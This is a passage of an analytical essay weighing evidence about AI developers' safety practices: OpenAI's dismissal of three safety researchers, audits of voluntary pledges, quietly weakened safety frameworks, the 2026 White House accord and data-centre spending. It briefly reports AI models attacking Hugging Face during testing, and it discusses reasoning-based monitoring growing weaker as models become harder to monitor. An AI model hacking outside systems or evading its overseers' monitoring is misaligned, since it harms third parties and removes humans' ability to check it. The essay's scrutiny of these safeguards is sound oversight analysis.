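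Leaked emails are nevertheless a selected sample. Staff at a large company send many warnings, and the ones that reach a newspaper are usually those that came true and got a bad reply. If, to use invented figures, executives at a careful developer dismiss 2% of warnings and executives at a careless one dismiss 30%, a leaker with hundreds of exchanges to choose from would probably find an embarrassing one at either company. How much one such exchange should count therefore depends on how many the leaker had to choose from.

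| Warnings the leaker could choose from | Chance of at least one bad reply, careful developer | Chance of at least one bad reply, careless developer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| 5 | 10% | 83% | about 9 |
| 100 | 87% | almost 100% | about 1.2 |

The leak should probably count for a lot, because employees can't have sent very many warnings like this one, which was about monitoring the company's newest models and went to top executives. If they had sent a hundred that year, even a careful company would probably have produced one reply as bad as this.

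The same report describes outside security researchers who found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages. The researchers said the company disregarded them at first. They weren't involved in the dispute over monitoring, so their experience is some evidence that the executives' reply wasn't an isolated lapse. But they may have had their own reasons to complain, since people who report software flaws often feel that companies ignore them.

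### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

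On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They deny dealing with outsiders in ways that went beyond their jobs. They also deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site, which had reported on 1 September that the design of OpenAI's new Astra model could make it harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their own efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to such designs.

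OpenAI answered the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company also said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never fired anyone for doing so. OpenAI praised the three researchers' work and their willingness to challenge ideas.

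*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of the two sides. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons for the firings. The researchers each described what the company had told them. Balesni's version appears in an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), by Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral.

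| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager who helped run work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported the mistake within minutes |
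| Mikita Balesni | Tested models for misbehaviour and sought agreement between companies on monitoring | "Speaking too much" to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

The two sides agree on several facts. Korbak and colleagues accept in their letter that Korbak and Balesni communicated extensively with outsiders and that Wang opened an email not meant for her. OpenAI accepts that the three had raised concerns. Much of the dispute is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI calls them "clear policies", while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was making up its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along.

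The three worked unusually closely with outside organisations, which fits both explanations of their dismissal equally well. A company that disliked scrutiny would want to get rid of such people, but employees who handle confidential material with outsiders every day also have more chances to break the rules. The public posts by the three are just as ambiguous. According to their letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and nearly all of them presumably kept their jobs. This counts against the idea that OpenAI dismisses anyone who speaks about safety, though the company might still object to more specific criticism.

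Koch emphasises the timing. On 12 September Altman had called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea", and two days before the dismissals OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that included a commitment to outside auditing. Koch thinks OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then punished people for sharing it. OpenAI may instead have become stricter about informal contact because it was about to give evaluators formal access.

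The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. According to BNN Bloomberg, OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. A contract with METR would make it somewhat less likely that OpenAI wanted to stop working with METR, but METR could still get less information than Korbak used to provide.

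The text of the policy as it stood in August, Korbak's messages to METR, and the date of Wang's request to remove her access could settle much of the argument. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel files, but it could offer to show the records to someone both sides trust, and the researchers could offer their consent. Either offer would be informative, because making it would be riskier for a side that had misdescribed the records.

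Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals may have frightened the people who remain. Wang wrote that colleagues who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups "could be next". If staff believe her, they will speak up less, and their silence after October 2026 will be weaker evidence that they are content than it was before.

### What makes an insider's account more or less credible

Giving up money is mainly evidence of sincerity. Kokotajlo and Coxon both accepted losses that someone merely seeking attention would probably have avoided. The three dismissed researchers may also have lost equity, but they didn't choose to, so their losses aren't evidence of whether they believe what they wrote.

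An employee's claim is easier to check when it cites documents or describes specific events. Wang's account of the email can be checked, unlike the statement "The companies are gambling with our lives", because it involves a request to the IT department and a report to an executive, both of which should have left records. An honest witness risks little by including such details, but someone who is making up a story gives the company a chance to disprove it. If OpenAI had a record showing that Wang never asked for her access to be removed, it could say so.

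Accusers can also take on more expense and risk by going to court, as an xAI engineer did in June 2026. They usually have to pay lawyers or find some willing to take the case, and may face penalties for lying under oath. A court can order a company to hand over documents that no journalist could obtain. But accusers may win damages, so suing is weaker evidence of disinterest than giving up equity.

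People are most believable when they say things that don't help them. The dismissed researchers had reason to say that OpenAI had always suppressed dissent. They wrote instead that until the week of their dismissal they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that they were immensely proud to have worked there. This makes it more likely that OpenAI's safety staff were free to argue before October. But executives may not have acted on what they heard, as the emails about monitoring suggest.

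A grievance weakens testimony, especially about motives. A person who has just lost a job can usually describe a meeting accurately but is badly placed to judge why the employer called it. Korbak's report that a guard took his badge and walked him out is unlikely to be wrong. Balesni's belief that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests is a judgement about other people's reasons, and the company's denial is no better supported.

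Employees who leave for a competitor gain a reason to want their old employer to look worse. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within two weeks. He may well have chosen Anthropic because he believed what he had written, but the new job still gave him that reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in reply that the company had a lot more to do, which is more useful for judging Leike's criticism than any guess about his motives.

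Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. If OpenAI has doubled in size every year, someone who left two years ago worked at a company a quarter as large, with different models and mostly different colleagues. Although Kokotajlo is an excellent source on the exit agreement OpenAI offered him in 2024, he is a poor source on how the company tested Astra.

Several witnesses are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent of one another. The three dismissed researchers co-wrote a letter and have the same dispute with the same employer, so on most points they should count as little more than one witness. Coxon and Hubinger are a better pair of witnesses, because one had left and the other still had a job to protect. But Hubinger had read Coxon's post before agreeing with it, and both had worked at Anthropic, where they may have absorbed the same opinions.

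### What stayers and leavers agree on

People who stay at a company have reasons to judge it too favorably, and people who leave in anger have reasons to judge it too harshly. If both biases operate, the truth should usually lie between the two accounts. In the workforce example, about 4% of the current employees who speak publicly doubt that the company is careful, compared with 67% of those who have left. The true figure for everyone who ever worked there is 20%, much closer to the current employees' figure.

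Knowing how many people have left narrows the range. In the example, 12% of everyone who joined has left, so the leavers' answers should get 12% of the weight. That gives an estimate of about 12% doubters, which is still too low because the current employees who speak in public are more favourable than their silent colleagues. Only a confidential survey of all current employees would correct the remaining error.

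Looking for points that a critic and the company both accept is more useful for particular facts than for opinions. When both accept a claim, neither side's bias is a good explanation for it.

| Question | Critics' account | Account of the company or its current staff | What both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic have an adequate plan for superintelligence? | Coxon says it is gambling | Hubinger says it has no plan yet | The problem remains unsolved |
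| Did OpenAI monitor its test models well enough? | Two employees warned that it didn't | OpenAI says its monitoring missed the Hugging Face attack | The monitoring failed at least once |
| Are OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor? | Korbak and colleagues say monitoring is getting harder | OpenAI's chief scientist says the trend is negative | Monitoring is getting harder |
| Could safety staff raise concerns before October 2026? | Korbak and colleagues say they could | OpenAI says they could | Yes, though executives didn't have to act |
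| Why did OpenAI dismiss the three researchers? | For putting safety first | For breaking clear policies | Almost nothing |

The third row probably matters most for safety. Developers catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which works only while that reasoning stays readable and accurate. Both the dismissed researchers and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have described this safeguard as fragile, though they disagree about much else. Koch notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor, and that the company's own paper describes Astra as harder to monitor. This evidence indicates that one of OpenAI's main safeguards has been getting weaker, whoever was right about the dismissals.

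Current and former employees can agree and still be wrong if they share a bias. Many of Anthropic's staff were worried about AI before they joined, so a current and a former employee who both call the situation alarming may be expressing a view they already held. They may also leave out the same facts because the same confidentiality rules bind them.

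## Audits that compare pledges with conduct

Outsiders can check a written promise more easily than an insider's opinion, because it is dated and an auditor can compare its wording with what the company did afterwards. Researchers have done this for several sets of promises by AI developers. Their scores show less than they seem to, because the researchers mostly had to rely on the companies' own publications for evidence of conduct as well as for the promises.

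### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on whether they had kept these commitments.

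The commitments were too loosely worded to mark as simply kept or broken, so Wang and colleagues turned each of 30 excerpts from them into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point for each question on which it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

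The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

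A zero may only mean that a company kept quiet. The researchers didn't count leaks, journalism or outside analysis, and the companies had mostly never promised to publish proof that they were keeping the commitments. A company with excellent security might say nothing about it for fear of helping thieves, and would score the same as a company with no security. But at least one company had published enough to earn a point on each of the three security questions, so Wang and colleagues think the others could safely say more.

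A point may also reflect good publicity. Meta earned one for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that made no audio or image models got all four points for labelling AI-made audio and images, because they had nothing to label. Those points are 13% of the total. Without them, a company that scored 37% would have 27% on the remaining questions.

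OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in May 2024, couldn't lower its score. None of the 30 questions covered them, and the researchers gave credit for a good action even if the company also did something that contradicted it.

The scores also don't show whether signing changed the companies' conduct. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments. If so, those companies might have scored nearly as well without signing.

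### Newer scorecards and what they measure

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made a promise that is much easier to check. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each of them to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework describes which dangerous abilities a developer will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Nine months after the French summit, eight of the 20 signatories had still not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

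The other 12 kept that promise, but their frameworks commit them to fairly little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are natural in a young field, but a company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more.

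All 12 frameworks scored badly on defining how much risk is too much, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this vagueness makes it hard to determine whether companies have kept their commitments. They scored only what the frameworks promise, so companies get no credit for doing more than they wrote down.

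The Future of Life Institute also tries to cover practice. For its July 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using a survey and public material up to 3 June. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where 4 is an A. The institute doesn't publish each reviewer's grades, so readers can't tell whether the gaps between companies are larger than the disagreements among reviewers.

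Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its worries. It also reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. Three of those four got the index's only failing grades, which may partly reflect missing information. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

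| Audit | What it scored | Evidence | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether 16 companies kept the 2023 commitments | Company publications to the end of 2024 | 13% to 83%, average 53% |
| Stelling and colleagues | What 12 safety frameworks promise | The frameworks themselves | 8% to 34%, median 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices at nine companies | Public material to June 2026 and a survey | F to C+ |

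Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in both the index and the White House study, though in opposite order. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because both scorecards depend largely on what companies publish, and a careless developer could rise in either ranking by hiring a few good writers to improve its documents. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the latest index, and the institute praised it for describing its risks in more detail and for paying people who report certain dangerous flaws. Meta spends very little on the extra detail compared with the payments, which it must make each time somebody finds such a flaw.

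Outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks are still scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this partly to a lack of public information and standard external audits.

### Promises that change after publication

Developers also rewrite their frameworks, so an auditor may be scoring a company against a promise it no longer makes. The Seoul signatories expected their approaches to change, and promised to explain publicly what changed and why.

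Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tested how complete those explanations are. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive versions from seven developers, one commitment at a time, and asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would have learned of each important change. Eight of the revisions came with an account, and these contained 392 important changes. For 64% of those changes, the reader would have learned at most that something in that area was different. For 30%, the account gave no hint of the change.

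Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers failed to properly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

The developers look somewhat better if the changes are counted differently. They also added 173 new commitments, and if those count as changes, the weakened, removed and relocated ones make up just under half of the total. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the 64% to 49%. Zhu worked alone and used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of classification and for the consistency checks, so no second person has confirmed the results.

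Zhu suggests that the people who write the summaries may be most enthusiastic about what they have added, and doesn't accuse anyone of hiding changes on purpose. But the effect helps a careless developer, which gets credit for a strict framework when it publishes one and can loosen it later at little risk, because few people compare two long documents line by line. A developer could remove most of this doubt with almost no extra work by publishing a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, but only Anthropic does so.

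### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it released version 3.0, which no longer requires it to stop unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the less careful ones will set the pace and the world may be no safer.

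The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. Its reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause, and complained of a "moving goalpost". One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. That promise has no exception for what competitors do. However, the companies set the thresholds themselves and had reserved the right to change their approach.

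Version 3.0 is also the largest revision in Zhu's study. Of its 86 important changes, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were additions. Zhu found that Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its promises to act alone, but that readers could fully identify only 28 of the changes from its account. Anthropic never mentioned, for example, that it had ended a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. It has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one.

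Anthropic's argument about competitors may well be right, but it was just as strong in 2023, when the company made the promise. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, has recommended conditional commitments for this situation, in which a developer promises to take an expensive step if it gets assurance that its rivals will too, and explains what would count as assurance. The company has less reason to abandon such a promise later, although it sounds weaker than an unconditional one.

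The unconditional promise earned Anthropic trust for more than two years, but a careless developer could have made the same promise and dropped it just before it became hard to keep. From outside, that would look much the same as a careful developer honestly changing its mind. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know whether Anthropic had a model in February 2026 that the unconditional promise would have stopped. Anthropic later paused releases of new advanced models, which is some evidence that it still holds models back when no rule requires it to.

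### A missing number at Google and missing explanations at xAI

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Zhu found that one version described this speed-up as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". A later version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number, though Google's announcement said it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

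Without the number, Google's later claim that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end is harder to verify. Under the earlier wording, someone with access to Google's records could have checked whether research was going twice as fast as in 2020–2024. Now Google has to decide what counts as substantial and which years to compare.

Google may have had a good reason, because research speed is hard to measure and the "e.g." meant that doubling was only an example. The next revision of its framework was better. It strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, and Google's account of the changes was the most complete of the eight Zhu examined.

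xAI published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, just in time for the French summit, and wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months. The update didn't appear until August, and in the meantime xAI released Grok 4, which may have been the most capable model in the world at the time. A plan is weaker than a promise, and a three-month delay would matter less if xAI hadn't released such a model during it.

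The company has since kept revising the framework. Zhu's figures for the four revisions since the first draft total 88 important changes, 43 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. xAI published no explanation for any of the 88 changes. This looks like a clear failure to give the public the reasons it had promised when it signed the Seoul commitments. xAI also did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, so its own account is missing.

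This is the easiest of these cases to judge because anyone can look for an explanation and find none. The other disputes depend on internal records or on what a company meant.

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. The company said it would spend 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on this problem over four years. Many people inside and outside OpenAI understood this as a budget for the new team.

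A critic who tracks AI companies' promises says the team never received that share. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. When senators asked that summer whether OpenAI still planned to honour the pledge, the company said it did. It described a commitment of at least 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to "AI safety over a multi-year period", and said this had always covered work across the company.

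The original announcement gives OpenAI some support. It called the new team the company's "chief" bet but said that many teams would contribute. The critic accepted this but noted that the wording had also changed from controlling superintelligence in the 2023 promise to AI safety in general in the 2024 reply. AI safety in general could include stopping today's chatbot from giving rude or dangerous answers, and OpenAI was presumably going to pay for much of that work anyway.

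OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, though many people thought it had promised a fifth of all its computing power. Developers' computing power has grown greatly since then. If OpenAI had 100 units at the time and has 1,000 now (both figures are invented), the pledge would require 20 units, or 2% of the current total.

OpenAI's four-year pledge runs until July 2027, and the company never published a schedule. It could therefore have devoted almost no computing power to the problem so far without breaking the pledge. Outsiders can't show that OpenAI has kept the pledge either, because they don't know how much computing power it had in 2023, how much has gone to safety or what it counts as safety.

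A careless developer could have made this promise without doing any new work, by relabelling its existing work. The promise would have been much harder to fake if OpenAI had defined the eligible research in advance, published the hours of computing time every quarter, and had someone outside the company check the figures.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after disclosing that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

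The Next Web first published *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which repeated a Financial Times report, without asking OpenAI for comment. The outlet later said it should have asked. OpenAI then told it, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

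OpenAI gave responsibility for different risks to senior people in existing teams, and Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The two sides mostly agree on these facts but disagree about whether a team still exists when its work is divided this way.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The argument is reasonable because people who work alongside a model's builders may notice problems that a separate team would miss, but they may also find it harder to tell those colleagues that a model isn't ready.

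OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams, which makes the worrying interpretation somewhat more likely. But in early August the company slowed down its next model because it found that the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold it called critical. Somebody at OpenAI was evidently still making such decisions after the reorganisation, though the company hasn't said who.

Careful and careless developers both reorganise their staff, so a reorganisation is weak evidence of either. Knowing who can stop a release, and whether anyone can overrule them, would be more useful. The Future of Life Institute had already recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group. If they still have that power, they could have overruled the Preparedness team even if it had stayed intact.

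### What voluntary promises did in the chemical industry

None of these audits can show whether making a promise leads AI companies to behave better. Researchers would also need similar records from companies that made no promise. They do have such records for American chemical companies.

In December 1984, a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental principles that members had to accept, but with no explicit penalties for ignoring them. American law required large plants to report the toxic chemicals they released, whether or not their owners belonged to the association.

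In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used those reports to compare members with other chemical companies. They found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that plants whose owners took part released about 16% more pollution, adjusted for toxicity, than they would have otherwise.

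The chemical studies are a reason to start with low expectations of any pledge that has no penalty attached. A company with a poor record has at least as much to gain from joining a voluntary programme as one with a good record, and joining takes little effort if nobody checks. But the studies cover one programme in one industry, so they are weak evidence of what AI companies will do. Many AI company employees also worry about the dangers themselves, and the most alarming accidents could harm the companies too.

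The researchers could detect the problem only because plants had to report their releases in a standard format. AI developers publish nothing comparable about how carefully they test their models, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for much longer.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee all three.

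The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. The first two columns of the table summarise the White House statement as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The other two assess how easily outsiders could check each commitment and how little effort a careless developer would need to meet it.

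| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check | Cheapest way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names a team, but not what power it has | Give existing staff a new title |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it | Hire a friendly firm for a narrow task |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The whole document | Publish a vague roadmap with distant dates |
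| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them | Set standards that it already meets |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet as a committee and check that the company is complying | Whether the committee met, if the company discloses it | Aim for a meeting without holding one |

The deadlines are an improvement on the 2023 commitments because outsiders can check whether a company has met them. On 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. But meeting the deadline will be weak evidence of care, because it is so easy to do. Suppose 98% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones would hire an auditor on time (both figures are invented). A reader who thinks a company is 50% likely to be careful should raise that only to 52% if it meets the deadline, but lower it to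 about 17% if it doesn't.

The auditors have no deadline. They will report to a committee of the company's board, and the published commitments don't require anyone to make the findings public.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack or gain access to other systems in unintended ways. This is the hardest promise in the accord to fake, because a developer can't satisfy it by writing a document, and a breach has a victim outside the company who may notice it and has no reason to keep it secret.

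Wang and colleagues recommended in 2025 that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role in the industry and publicly verifiable. The accord sets deadlines, but its commitments are the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for Anthropic. Wang and colleagues also suggested that companies publish a report six months after signing, listing what they had done about each commitment and what they would have done anyway. A report on this accord would be due at the end of March 2027, but none of the announced deadlines is for one.

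## Capital spending, contracts and investments

Almost any AI company could afford to meet the White House accord's deadlines, which require little more than documents and appointments. By contrast, the largest technology companies are spending too much on data centres for it to be for show, and people who distrust developers' words often treat this spending as a better guide to what they believe. It is a good guide to some of their beliefs, since a company that pays for a data centre almost certainly expects to find customers for it. But a company can build one without testing its models carefully.

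### How much the companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Some of this has little to do with AI. Amazon, for example, spent only $51 billion of its $79 billion on its cloud computing unit. Still, most of these companies have raised their forecasts for the year since January, and all four expect to spend more than they did then.

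| Company | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power under long contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's largest contracts are with Oracle (about $300 billion) and Microsoft ($250 billion).

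Anthropic had to describe its contracts in its filing to sell shares to the public. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the computers (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It also has deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The November version of the filing put all its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with some running until 2045 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). Published totals vary a good deal, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because not everyone counts leases and optional capacity.

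OpenAI also raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. By October, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What the spending shows about their forecasts

If the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic secretly agreed with Uljan Sharka that AI has reached a plateau, they probably would not have signed these contracts. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. It owes $70.7 billion on its commitments in the 12 months after September. Without growth, those payments alone would exceed its revenue.

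After the first 12 months, the payments rise to an average of about $117 billion a year, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030. Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of its customers can reduce their usage or leave at short notice. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay. Its cash would cover a shortfall for a while, but a real plateau in revenue could ruin it.

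The spending has also noticeably reduced the bigger companies' free cash flow, which is the money a company has left after running its business and paying for its investments. The four companies in the table had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the 12 months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Investors don't always approve of the spending. Amazon's shares fell in October, as Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, so an executive who wanted only to please the stock market that week would have announced a cut in spending.

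Companies don't build data centres mainly to impress the public, so a data centre is better evidence than a press release. CSET points out that not all signals are intentional, and a company has less reason to fake a signal it isn't trying to send.

But the spending may rest on a modest forecast. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said he believed the cloud unit's sales could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald, who counts how often the companies mention superintelligence when they report results, found no mentions by Amazon or Google. Their data centres are strong evidence that they expect AI to be useful and profitable, but much weaker evidence that they expect it to surpass people at everything.

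Amodei has signed contracts that could bankrupt Anthropic if AI progress stops, so he probably means it when he says that AI capable of improving itself may arrive soon. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

### Hedging and the fear of missing out

A company can spend heavily on AI without believing that AI will succeed. Suppose it can spend $200 billion for a chance at a business worth $1 trillion (these figures are invented). The gamble is profitable on average if the chance is above 20%. Now suppose the company would also lose $300 billion of its existing business to rivals if AI succeeded and it hadn't built anything. If AI succeeds, building is then worth $1.3 trillion more than not building, so the gamble is worth it at any chance above about 15%.

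A reader can infer from heavy spending that a company takes the possibility of success seriously, but not that it thinks success is likely. Managers may also copy their competitors because wasting money when everybody else does is less embarrassing than being the only one to miss out. If so, heavy spending by four companies is weaker evidence than four independent decisions to spend would be.

Some companies have also made deals that let them profit whichever AI developer succeeds. Google makes its own Gemini models, but it has also invested in Anthropic, sells it computing power and buys its products. SpaceX, whose owner Elon Musk founded xAI, rents chips to Anthropic. Their spending supports the forecast that at least one developer's AI will be in demand, but it doesn't show that they believe any particular developer's claims about what its models will do.

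Anthropic and OpenAI can't hedge in this way, so their contracts are stronger evidence of what they expect. But the money they are risking is largely other people's. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its shareholders would lose their investments and its suppliers would lose future payments, while the founders would keep whatever they had already cashed out. People who get much of the gain and bear only part of the loss can reasonably accept worse odds than 20%.

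Investment by outsiders has a similar weakness. Someone who bought shares in May might have hoped to sell them at a higher price after the public share sale in November, and they could make a profit that way even if AI disappointed everyone in 2030.

### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Critics of the AI boom often complain that suppliers are funding their own customers' purchases. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on the supplier's computers, both can announce a large deal although little cash has moved between them on net.

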